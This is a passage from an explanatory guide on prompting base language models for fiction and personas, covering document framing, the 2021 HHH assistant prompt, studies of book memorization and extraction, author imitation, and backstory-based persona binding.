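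A prompt made of quotations can produce unoriginal text. *This inspirational art quote does not exist* describes a GPT-3 prompt containing real remarks by artists such as Gustav Klimt and Henry Moore. Most of the roughly 40 responses were clichés, and a few copied real quotations, including Bob Ross's remark about happy little accidents. Famous remarks by famous people are the most predictable content for such a list. Using less familiar speakers or a narrower subject would make stock phrases less likely.

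### What each part contributes

A title suggests a subject and a tone, and in Sabeti's samples it often supplied the first line as well. The author's name suggests a country, a period and perhaps a level of skill. A famous author's name also suggests that author's style, while an invented name leaves the rest of the frame more room to shape the text. A date narrows the vocabulary, the technology and what the characters can know. The title, author and date work best when they agree. A Victorian title with a publication date of 2015 may lead to a pastiche, because modern texts with such titles usually are pastiches.

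The editor's note is the natural place to describe the story you want. A request such as "make it sad and don't explain the ending" would be odd in a printed story, and a model might continue it with more requests. An editor can instead write that readers sent the magazine letters for months asking what the ending meant. This presents the wish as a fact about the story, which can then follow in the same document.

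Sample passages show what a description leaves out, such as sentence length, how much characters say aloud, and where a scene stops. Speaker labels show whose turn it is. They also let the program running the model end generation as soon as the model writes the other speaker's label.

The prompt should end partway through the text that the model is meant to continue. If it ends after the editor's note, the model may write a second note, a list of contents or a dedication. Adding a heading rules out some of these, and adding half a sentence of the story rules out nearly all of them. The prompt should end with a word or a colon, not a space. Most tokens for English words include the space before them, so a trailing space creates a token sequence that is rare in the model's training text.

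A prompt can be very short if its layout is distinctive. *Language Ex Machina* is an essay written mostly by code-davinci-002, an OpenAI base model. The prompt was a heading about natural language as executable code, followed by the symbol that begins a quoted passage in web formatting. An essay that opens with a quotation under such a heading is a recognisable kind of document. But a person chose among the continuations and made small edits, so the essay didn't result from the two-line prompt alone.

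Anything the document leaves open can change between runs. Kang and colleagues point out that a few traits never specify one person, so two runs from the same short description may invent incompatible details. They don't regard this as an error, because each run describes a different person who fits the description. If the model gives a diary's narrator a brother in Tuesday's entry and the writer wants to keep him, that entry has to stay in the prompt.

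### The 2021 assistant prompt

The best-documented long prompt of this kind was for an assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), researchers at the AI company Anthropic placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before a user's message and let a base model continue. The user jareddk posted the text on the code-sharing site GitHub as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*.

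The prompt opens like an editor's note: "Below are a series of dialogues between various people and an AI assistant." The note describes the assistant in the third person as polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable", and says that its caution doesn't get too much in the way of being useful. It introduces a collection of transcripts and never addresses the model. The transcripts follow, separated by rows of dashes, with each turn labeled "Human" or "Assistant".

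The conversations then show the behavior the note describes. Someone asks whether salt matters when making spaghetti, and the assistant checks that they mean salting the water, then suggests cooking two small pots and tasting both. Asked about a 1996 election in Bangladesh, it recommends looking the answer up, but when the person has no internet access, it offers what it remembers and asks them to check the facts later. It recites a Yeats poem and says it may have misremembered it. It also revises an essay, writes Python, and talks with someone uneasy about a friend's parenting.

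This variety helps with the contamination that Reynolds and McDonell found. Spaghetti, string theory and a tingling hand are unrelated subjects, so none of them looks like part of the pattern. The layout and the assistant's manner stay the same throughout. The dashes also mark each conversation as separate, which makes spaghetti less likely to reappear in the next one.

To use the prompt, a program adds the user's message after the "Human" label, then adds the "Assistant" label and lets the model write. The program stops generation when the model produces "Human:". Otherwise, a base model would often write the user's next question too, because transcripts contain both sides of a conversation.

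The conversations include no examples of the assistant refusing a harmful request, but the prompted models often avoided harm. The note describes a character who would probably decline such requests, so the prompt works partly by implying behavior that its examples don't show. Larger models benefited more from the prompt than smaller ones.

A prompt of this length takes up a large part of the context window every time it is used. The Anthropic researchers therefore trained a model to give the same probabilities without the prompt as it had given with it, a method they called context distillation. This frees the space, but the resulting model is no longer a pure base model, because its weights now favour one character.

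### "Prophecies"

The pseudonymous writer janus, an early and heavy user of GPT-3, used the quotation form for fiction in "Prophecies", a long page that opens with the note *some quotes are apocryphal*. The entry headed "8 A.D." is a passage from Ovid, spoken by the god Janus. Later entries quote Milton in 1644 on the life that books contain, the mathematician I. J. Good in 1963 on the language skills of a future intelligent machine, and the novelist Italo Calvino in 1967 on literature as a game of combinations. Each entry has the same layout, with a year, a quotation, a speaker and usually the title of a work.

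The years continue to 2026, and invented entries increasingly replace real ones. Anthony Burgess, who died in 1993, appears under 2020 with a passage about Kafka and automata. The 2025 entries include a "Final Blog Entry?" attributed to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who died in 2002. Base models wrote the invented entries, and janus selected them with a branching tool, covered in a later section. As some of the predicted years arrived, janus added real quotations from them.

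The year headings are a main reason the model writes about the future. In a list that has moved forward from Ovid to the present, the most probable next heading is a slightly later year. After that heading, the document appears to come from someone who has already lived through the year, so the model can write about 2025 as a memory or a news report. A request for predictions would more likely produce an article full of "may" and "could". The opening note makes it plausible for invented entries to appear in the same list as real ones. Nearly all the chosen quotations are about language, machines or texts that come alive, which keeps the subject consistent as the voices change.

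The order within each entry also matters. Sabeti's prompts gave the author first, so the name could influence the whole story. In "Prophecies" the speaker comes after the quotation, so the model writes the passage first and then a name to go with it. This allows a wide range of voices and some very strange attributions. A writer who wants a particular speaker can put the name before the text.

In *Claude's Dark Spiritual AI Futurism*, a later user gave Claude Opus, an instruction-tuned model, the entries up to 2022 and asked for more quotations from 2023 onwards. With a base model, the heading "2023" could have replaced the request.

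"Prophecies" shows what a base model can do with this form, but not how often it succeeds, because Janus kept the entries that worked and reported no success rate. Nobody has compared the list with a version that lacks the opening note or the years.

### A few examples in the right style

Later work measured how few examples a base model needs. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, got the base version of Llama 2 to behave like a chat model by searching 9,716 sample questions for those most like the user's and putting them in the prompt with their answers. These examples took up to 3,000 tokens, with the most relevant ones nearest the end.

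A shorter, fixed prompt worked better. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) wrote a 1,011-token prompt containing a general description of an assistant and three questions with answers. They rewrote the answers in the style people seemed to like in chatbots, with a friendly restatement of the question, a numbered list where suitable, and a short closing summary. They tested the prompt on 1,000 requests, and GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, clarity and safety. The table gives the averages.

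| Model | Base, plain template without examples | Base, three restyled examples | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not listed | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Ordinary examples helped far less. Llama 2 7B scored 3.18 with a few plainly written answers and 3.72 with examples retrieved for each question. The description at the top of the restyled prompt accounts for some of the remaining difference, but the style of the examples clearly mattered. Replacing the three examples with three others barely changed Mistral's score. Llama 2 70B reached 4.62 with just one example.

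Lin and colleagues also studied where tuning changes a model's output by checking how the base version ranked each word in a tuned model's replies. For Llama 2 7B, the base model ranked the tuned model's word first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The differences were largest at the start of a reply and mostly involved words such as "However" and "Thank". Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could write a fluent answer by itself.

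That is a strong argument for writing the first few words of the last entry, since they have so much influence on what follows. It is weaker evidence that base and tuned models are nearly the same, because at each point the base model was given everything the tuned model had already written, which made agreement much more likely. Without that text, the base model might never have begun such a reply.

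These scores are limited evidence about fiction. Tuned models graded how well base models imitated an assistant, although human judges agreed with them in 87.8% of paired comparisons. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable next token, so the results don't show whether the prompt preserves a base model's variety. They also say that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents. For a story, the samples in the prompt should already have the qualities the writer wants, because a base model given three competent but dull passages will probably produce another like them.

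### From an instruction to a complete frame

Suppose a writer wants a quiet ghost story told by a clerk who weighs lorries entering and leaving a quarry. The obvious prompt is "Write a ghost story about a weighbridge clerk." A base model might continue with "Use at least three of this week's spelling words", because sentences like the prompt appear in homework assignments. I invented this example and the unwanted continuations below. Each addition to the prompt makes one of the continuations below less likely.

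| Addition | Unwanted continuation |
|---|---|
| A title and author in place of the instruction | More homework |
| An anthology, its editor and the year 1974 | A web page with comments, or a clerk with a mobile phone |
| The number 7 before the title | The book's introduction or list of contents |
| A sentence about the author's job | A narrator who has plainly never seen a quarry |
| A remark that nobody in the story sees a ghost | A pale figure at the gate by the second paragraph |
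| "We print it complete" | A summary, an extract or a review |
| A first paragraph of the story | Another editor's note, or narration in the third person |
| A second paragraph that breaks off after "and" | A new scene, or more explanation of how weighbridges work |

The complete frame is about 150 words long:

> NIGHT SHIFT: STORIES FROM THE WORKS
> edited by P. R. Tansley (1974)
>
> 7. The Weighbridge
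> by Doreen Hask
>
> *Doreen Hask kept the weighbridge at a limestone quarry near Buxton for nineteen years and wrote in the office between lorries. "The Weighbridge" is a ghost story, though nobody in it sees a ghost. We print it complete.*
>
> Every lorry went over the plate twice, empty coming in and full going out, and I wrote both figures in the book. Take one from the other and that was the load. Nobody needs brains for it. You need to be able to sit.
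>
> The Thursday after they buried Len Ottaway, his old Leyland came in with the new lad driving, and it was eleven stone over. I had the lad get down and I weighed it again. Then I went out in the wet and looked in the cab, and

Eleven stone is about 70 kilograms, roughly the weight of a man. The frame never explains this, and the model has to continue from where the clerk looks for the cause. The note describes the author, the two paragraphs demonstrate her voice, and a 1970s anthology of stories about work is a proxy for plain prose and a certain kind of humour.

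The writer should then generate several continuations and look for a fault they share. If the clerk keeps finding a body in the cab, the second paragraph could end "and there was nothing in it but his flask". If the prose keeps turning grand, another paragraph about the office kettle may help more than an adjective in the editor's note. A list of forbidden things, such as "No corpses, no blood, no screaming", is riskier because it introduces those things into the document and because few editors introduce a story that way.

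### What a longer prompt costs

The most visible drawback of adding samples is that their content reappears in later text. In "Prophecies", a machine called Mu appears in a 2025 entry about an AI research institute, then reappears with the institute in several 2026 entries under different speakers' names. The slogan "intellectual property is slavery" appears in a supposed newspaper report and again in a later monologue. The list began as separate quotations and turned into one continuing story. Janus may have chosen these continuations because they were connected, but the same repetition would be a fault in an anthology of unrelated stories.

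Varied samples make the model less likely to copy incidental details. Any feature of a single sample could be part of the pattern, even a dog or the rain, but with three samples the pattern is more likely to be what they all share. Samples for an anthology should share the qualities the writer wants to keep and differ in names, settings and plots. Searching for phrases that appear in both the samples and the continuation will catch direct copying.

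Samples can also make the form too rigid. If three stories each run to 200 words and end with a line of dialogue, the fourth probably will too. When Lin and colleagues went from three examples to eight, Llama 2 7B's safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97, but its other five scores fell and its average reply shrank from 200 words to 179. Each new piece the model writes becomes another sample, which can lead to the loops and drift covered later. Once a continuation has a steady voice, the writer can often delete the original samples and rely on the new text to maintain the style.

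Length also uses up the context window. The 4,600-word assistant prompt is about three times as long as Talkie's window. When a story outgrows the window, many programs drop the oldest text first, which removes the title, the date and the editor's note. It is better to keep the frame at the top and replace finished scenes in the middle with a sentence or two of summary, in a form that fits the document, such as "The story so far" in a magazine serial. A long frame takes less processing than it seems, because a program can store the computation for an unchanging opening and reuse it.

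Early details can lose influence on the continuation even when they still fit in the context window, as Kang and colleagues saw with speakers' goals. If the clerk's bad hip matters to the ending, she should mention it again shortly before she has to climb into the cab.

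## Getting a particular text: recitation and imitation

The weighbridge story has no original, so a model can only invent the rest of it. A prompt can also open with the first lines of a real book, which may be in the training data. The model might then recite the book's next sentences, exactly or nearly so, or imitate the book by writing new sentences in the same style. A user needs recitation to get a Keats ode and imitation to get a new chapter in Melville's voice.

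### Why one opening can lead to either

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a base model, with the openings of two novels in its training data. From "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the model wrote nearly the whole book. When given the first paragraph of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, it wrote a new monologue in the same hard-boiled voice, then returned to the opening paragraph and began again. It didn't reproduce the rest of the novel, even when given the first two pages.

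The monologue did contain names from the novel, including the hero, James Stark, and a man called Mason Faim. The model had learned something about the book, but this prompt did not get it to reproduce the book's sentences.

Recitation and imitation both follow from next-token prediction. If the model has memorized a passage, it assigns most of the probability to the book's next word at each step. Otherwise, the opening lines only narrow down what kind of narrator is speaking, and the model samples from what such a narrator might say.

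Given the same opening, a model can also recite the text on one run and imitate it on another. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), Llama 1 13B was given part of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and had a 14.3% chance of continuing with Fitzgerald's exact words. Two slightly altered versions had chances of 14.8% and 6.7%. A program that always took the most probable next token would write the 14.8% version every time and never the original.

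### How researchers measure recitation

Cooper and colleagues' 2025 method doesn't require the model to generate anything. They take 100 tokens of a book and treat the first 50 as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. They run the model once over the whole passage and read off the probability of each target token, given the true text before it. The product of those 50 probabilities is the chance that the model would write the target exactly:

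p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Over 100 tokens, this falls to 0.0027%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted when its probability is at least 0.1%, which for 50 tokens is an average of about 87% per token (the fiftieth root of 0.001).

That threshold is very demanding, even though it sounds low. Mistral Small 24B's base model had a perplexity of 10.7 on human Reddit comments, which is an average probability of about 9% per token. At that rate, the model would produce a given run of 50 tokens less than once in 10⁵¹ attempts.

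To cover a whole book, the researchers start a new 100-token window every ten characters of text, which gives about 27,000 overlapping windows for *The Great Gatsby*. Coverage is the share of the book's text, counted in characters, that falls inside at least one extracted target. The table shows how coverage changes with the probability required for extraction, for three models trained on both books.

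| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

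Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They picked half the books at random and chose the rest to include famous titles, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta. Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but it had memorized essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*.

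Models of similar size also differed widely. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model. Low coverage can also mean the prompt was too short. Lengthening the prompt from 50 to 800 tokens raised Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from about 12.5% to nearly 80%.

High coverage doesn't guarantee that a model can recite a book from beginning to end, because the method supplies the true text before every target. The *Harry Potter* run tested this separately, and the model soon had only its own output to continue. The program searched for highly probable wording and added a chapter heading whenever the model would have ended the document. The result scored 0.992 for word-level similarity to the published text, where 1 is a perfect match. Cooper and colleagues describe this as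 an extreme case. Given the first sentence of Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations", the same program reproduced the first 68% of the essay almost exactly, but no more.

### Telling memory from good prediction

A model can sometimes write a real sentence it has never seen because the sentence is predictable. The researchers checked for this with books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. In Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, every 50-token target had a probability below one in 10¹⁵, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

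Short passages are much less reliable evidence of recitation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 written later. With ten-token targets, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly, but the test also flagged 1.84% of the later passages. About a quarter of the apparent recitation could therefore have been ordinary prediction. With 50-token targets, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have earlier copies.

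The same researchers set a separate threshold for each book by measuring a later book by the same author. No truly new passage in the later books had a probability above 10⁻²¹, and in one case the limit was 10⁻²⁷. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the novel is very likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, so a prompt writer will never see it.

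Exact matching also misses some recitation. In the March 2026 study, Cooper and colleagues could extract 1.42% of Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B word for word, and 2.57% when they allowed small changes.

### What makes a text memorable to a model

How well a model memorizes a passage depends on how many copies are in the training data, relative to the data's total size. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on data in which they had inserted passages up to 256 times each, with the number of copies chosen at random. With the same number of copies, models trained on 100 billion tokens memorized more than models trained on 500 billion. The 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies to memorize a passage than the 1-billion-parameter models.

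How easily a passage can be extracted also depends on when it appears in training. Passages that appeared only in the first quarter had become harder to extract by the end, while those inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than passages spread over the whole run. A book in the final annealing mix is therefore probably easier to recite than one that appeared only at the start.

Famous books were the most memorized in the 2025 tests, but this may be mainly because people copy them so often. When Wei and colleagues controlled the number of copies, the 1-billion-parameter model memorized popular and unpopular books from Project Gutenberg about equally well, and the 8-billion-parameter model memorized the popular ones slightly better.

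The number of copies in the training data still poorly predicts how well a model remembers individual sentences. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) compared two model families on the same sentences and found that exposure and loss had a correlation of only −0.08 within books. The number of copies also doesn't seem to explain why Llama 3.1 70B remembers so much more than earlier Llama models of similar size, all of which trained on Books3. Model size predicts recall more reliably, and *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses this relationship to estimate a model's size from how well it recalls well-known texts.

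This suggests that a public-domain text is easiest to get from a large base model when the work has been widely copied and the prompt is a long opening passage in its usual printed wording. Llama 3.1 70B appears to have memorized James Joyce's *Ulysses* in full. Prompting with the opening of a minor Victorian novel will more often produce an imitation, which may be just as convincing to someone who doesn't know the book.

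### Copyright rulings

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on copyrighted books was fair use, an exception in US law that permits some unlicensed copying. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports that he did not extend this ruling to building a library of pirated books. Meta also won *Kadrey v. Meta*, where the court noted that neither side had shown a model reproducing sizable amounts of the books at issue. Those books included the Coates collection that contains "The Case for Reparations".

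Cooper and colleagues argue that a model that has memorized much of a book could itself count as a copy or derivative work, though courts had not been receptive to that argument when the paper was written. They also argue that memorization varies too much between books for a class action to settle the question for all authors. They expect courts to judge a copy in a model's output separately from the model, and say such a copy is less likely to be fair use, which is the point that most concerns someone publishing the output.

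Larger cases are still open. In October 2026, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, filed a brief opposing the defendants' motions to decide the combined OpenAI lawsuits without a trial. A federal appeals court has ruled against a defunct legal research startup in a dispute over Westlaw's content, but according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case.

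### Imitating an author

An author's name in a prompt draws on whatever the model has learned about that author. Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues (2025), in *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts*, trained models further on nineteenth-century fiction until a one-token prompt produced sentences in the voice of Dickens, Austen or Melville. This training strengthened the link between label and style, so a name alone may have less effect in an ordinary base model. The name of an author who barely appears in the training data will have almost no effect. A famous name, combined with a real title and first line, can lead the model to recite a book it has memorized.

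A sample passage helps most when the model doesn't know the author. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), texts that models wrote after seeing five samples of an author's writing were significantly closer to the author's measured style than texts written without samples, but the author's own writing was closer still.

Calling the text a parody explains why it describes, in a familiar author's voice, something that author never saw. It also makes recitation less likely, because a parody has to differ from the original. However, parodists exaggerate, so the model probably will too. In June 2020, an early GPT-3 tester used the base model to write literary parodies, including some of Harry Potter. With a well-adjusted prompt, the tester thought about one completion in five was worth showing, compared with one in 50 to 100 for poems from the older GPT-2. This is one enthusiast's estimate, and it reflects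 how entertaining the results were more than how closely they matched an author.

Suppose a writer wants Melville on the subject of a modern warehouse. The heading "Moby-Dick" followed by "Call me Ishmael." will probably produce more of *Moby-Dick*. An invented title with Melville's name is safer, but the barcode scanners will contradict the name. A collection of parodies removes the contradiction:

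> WITH APOLOGIES: PARODIES FOR NIGHT WORKERS
>
> 4. The Loading Bay
> after Herman Melville
>
> I had been eleven nights at the warehouse before the foreman would let me near the great door, and

If the results are too comic, the writer can call the book a collection of tributes and add another paragraph in the intended voice. Two or three sentences of real Melville would show his rhythm more accurately, but the model might go on to recite the chapter they came from.

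### How well the imitations work

Passing for a particular person is much harder than sounding roughly like a famous one. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked six tuned models, including Claude Opus and GPT 5.2, to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers from samples of their reviews. They used a separate model to represent each text's writing style as numbers, then measured the distance between texts. Two reviews by the same person were on average 0.20 apart, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. An imitation passed if it was less than 0.26 from the real reviews.

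Most of the models had difficulty imitating the reviewers, and most of their imitations resembled one another more than they resembled the reviewers' writing. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but Gupta and Ishihara found that it had copied sentences and phrases from the samples, far more than the reviewers repeated themselves. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reached a similar result with several kinds of prompt.

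Base models may do better, though the evidence is indirect. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared how closely models reproduce the variety of human writing across many kinds of text. The base version of Llama 3.1 did best overall in English. That fits the uniform style of tuned models' *New Yorker* endings, but reproducing variety across genres isn't the same as matching one author. A direct test would need to run something like the Amazon experiment on base models.

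Anyone who scores imitations automatically should first check that the measure can tell real authors apart. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that four general-purpose models for comparing texts gave overlapping scores to same-author and different-author pairs. Prediction loss works better. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a separate model on each of eight authors, attributed each test text to the author whose model predicted it with the lowest loss, and identified all eight authors correctly.

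A prompt writer can choose between two frames by placing the same little-known passage by the author after each one and keeping the frame that gives the passage lower perplexity. A famous passage would be a poor choice because the model may predict it well from memory after either frame.

### Checking whether a striking passage is new

Comparing the continuation with the samples in the prompt would have exposed Gemini 3 Pro's copying at once. The next step is to search the web and a large collection of books for the passage's most unusual phrases. The Wikipedia test showed that a match of six or seven ordinary words means little, but several matching unusual sentences are almost conclusive evidence of copying.

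A search for exact wording can miss a recited passage that differs by a few words. In the *Harry Potter* run, one line in the first chapter looked invented because it wasn't in Cooper and colleagues' copy. The line was in editions printed before 2004, but the publisher had since changed it to fit the later books. Searching for several short pieces of the passage catches this kind of variation. Searching for the characters' names also helps, since the *Sandman Slim* monologue contained no identifiable copied sentences but did use Kadrey's characters.

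Running the prompt again is a simple way to check for memorized text without a search engine, since memorized sentences tend to recur and new ones usually change from run to run. A passage with a 14% chance of appearing in each run will recur at least once in 20 more runs about 95% of the time. If the chance is only 1% per run, that figure falls to 18%, so a passage that never recurs could still be memorized.

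With an open model, the writer can also measure the probability of a passage of at least 50 tokens, given the text before it. An average near 87% per token is a strong warning sign of recitation. It is best to compare the passage with other continuations of the same prompt, because settings that favour probable tokens make all the model's output look more predictable. Repeated lines, page numbers and copyright notices also score highly, though they contain nothing an author would recognise as their own.

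None of these tests can prove that a passage is original. The model may have learned it from a book that no search engine covers, or it may have kept an author's plot and images while changing nearly every word.

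## Getting a particular character or person

An imitation of Melville only has to sound like him for a page or two, but a character has to remain the same person in scenes that no existing text describes. The way to achieve this is to narrow the range of possible speakers until the model writes consistently as one of them, which researchers call binding. In the mixture formula, a binding prompt moves most of the weight onto speakers who closely resemble each other.

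A prompt can get a base model to simulate a particular character or person by including a name, a list of traits, a backstory (a first-person life narrative) or samples of their speech.

| What the prompt contains | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A name | Whatever the training data associates with that name | Which version of a famous character; nearly everything about an unknown one |
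| A list of traits | The listed facts | Voice, history and how the traits combine |
| A backstory | History, voice and many attitudes it never states | Subjects far from anything in the story |
| Samples of speech | Vocabulary, rhythm and manner towards other people | Most of the facts of the person's life |

### Why a trait list fits so many people

Suppose a prompt describes a retired postman of 68, widowed and living in Leeds. Many men fit that description, and they differ in whether they have children, their religion, their temper and what they think of their old employer. If a continuation settles three such details, each with two equally likely answers, two continuations will agree on all three one time in eight. With ten such details, they will agree on all of them about once in a thousand times.

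As noted earlier, such runs describe two different men who both fit the prompt. In their September 2026 paper, Kang and colleagues advise adding every newly revealed trait to the context before asking anything else. Otherwise, a postman whose daughter stopped speaking to him in one scene may have no daughter in the next. For fiction, keeping the passage is usually better than keeping a note like "estranged from daughter", because the passage also shows how he talks about her.

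A longer list of traits won't necessarily help, because each trait can have less effect in a fuller profile. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a single trait shifted a model's choice between two answers. In most of the base models tested, a trait placed inside a full profile had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. The experiment doesn't show whether the other traits changed that trait's meaning or the profile's length diluted its effect.

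A base model can fail to stay in character even when the persona is a single trait. In *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave models 15 short personas, such as an introverted person, a careless person, or someone neither extroverted nor introverted. The models answered interview questions and wrote essays and social media posts, and GPT-4o scored each sentence for the assigned trait. The three base models matched the persona in 39% to 41% of the scored sentences, compared with 58% to 65% for the tuned models reported alongside them. Sentences spread evenly across the scale's three bands would have matched 33% of the time. The base models also varied more between repeated runs.

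This is the clearest evidence against using trait lists with base models, but the prompts were written as instructions, which suit tuned models. GPT-4o could assign a personality score to only 35% to 61% of the base models' sentences, which Shin and colleagues attribute to weaker instruction following. They didn't test the same traits in a novel or an interview transcript.

The tuned models had a different weakness. When GPT-4o wrote social media posts as a careless person, only 15% of its scored sentences were careless, whereas 99% were agreeable when it wrote as an agreeable person. Shin and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences pushes models towards socially desirable traits, which is a serious problem when the character is supposed to be difficult.

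### Anthology: binding with a life story

*Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) replaces the trait list with a life story written by a base model, aiming to simulate people who would answer opinion surveys as real respondents had. The method, Anthology, has four steps.

OpenAI's base model davinci-002 generated the stories by continuing the prompt "Question: Tell me about yourself", followed by "Answer:". One version of the prompt adds simple questions about age, upbringing and what matters to the person before "Answer:". The wording is plain because academic language tends to produce highly educated narrators. The model ran at temperature 1, which samples from its probabilities unchanged. The collection holds about 10,000 stories.

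One narrator, in their sixties, grew up hungry in the backwoods. Before payday, their mother would spend the narrator's allowance on long-stemmed roses at 29 cents each, when the narrator would rather have had bread and milk. A list could include "poor childhood", but it would probably leave out the roses and the narrator's reluctance to protest.

Moon and colleagues also tried generating stories from chosen demographics. The base models' stories sometimes didn't reflect these details, so the researchers used a tuned model instead. One of its stories begins with the narrator's age, sex and racial category, worded as on the survey form, and ends with gratitude for life's blessings.

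**Surveying each story.** GPT-4o extracts the narrator's age, income and education when the story states them. For everything else, a demographic question follows the story, and Llama 3 answers it 40 times. If 30 of the answers are "no degree", the narrator gets a 75% probability of having no degree.

**Match stories to real people.** For each real respondent i and story j, a program multiplies the probabilities that the story's narrator has each of the respondent's traits:

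w(i, j) = P(trait 1 matches) × P(trait 2 matches) × … × P(trait k matches).

Suppose Mrs Pell is over 65 without a degree and Mr Orr is over 65 with one. Three stories are available, with invented probabilities.

| Story | Over 65 | Has a degree | Weight for Mrs Pell | Weight for Mr Orr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| B | 50% | 20% | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
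| C | 10% | 90% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |

Greedy matching gives each person the story with the highest weight, so Mrs Pell and Mr Orr both get story A. One-to-one matching uses each story at most once and maximizes the total weight, so Mrs Pell gets B and Mr Orr gets A, for a total of 0.76. The reverse assignment totals only 0.64.

The program adds the respondent's real demographic details to the end of the matched story, then adds the survey questions one at a time. Each answer stays in the context, so it can influence the simulated person's later ones.

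A novelist who needs one character can skip most of the matching and pick the story that best suits the part.

### How well Anthology matched real surveys

Moon and colleagues tested the method on three waves of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a recurring survey of US adults. The waves covered food and medicine (2018), politics (2021), and AI and human enhancement (2021). The researchers used six to eight questions from each wave and about 2,500 respondents.

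The paper compares Anthology with presenting the same demographic facts as first-person sentences ("Bio") or as questions with answers ("QA"). The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between simulated and human answers, which measures how much probability would have to move along the answer scale, and how far, to make the two match. A lower distance is better. The Anthology rows use the freely generated stories with greedy matching.

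| Base model and prompt | Food and medicine | Politics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, Bio | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B, QA | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3 70B, Anthology | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, Bio | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, QA | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, Anthology | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Two random halves of the human sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

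The paper's headline gains are up to 18% in matching the distribution of answers and 27% in consistency, meaning how closely the correlations between answers resemble those in the human data. Both percentages compare greedy matching with random matching of the same stories. Llama's improvement in distance over the better of the two baselines was 3% to 10%, and Mixtral did worse than Bio on two of the three surveys. All the simulations were much further from the human answers than two halves of the human sample were from each other.

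The random matching attached a real respondent's demographics to a backstory that might belong to someone quite different. For Llama, the resulting distance on the food and medicine survey was 0.270, which is worse than Bio or QA, which supplied no backstory. A rich backstory that contradicts the character sheet can therefore give worse results than no backstory.

### Longer interviews and "deep binding"

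A model could match a group's survey results by answering as outsiders imagine the group would. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) calls this shallow binding. In deep binding, the model answers as a member of the group would, including the mistakes a member would make about the opposing group.

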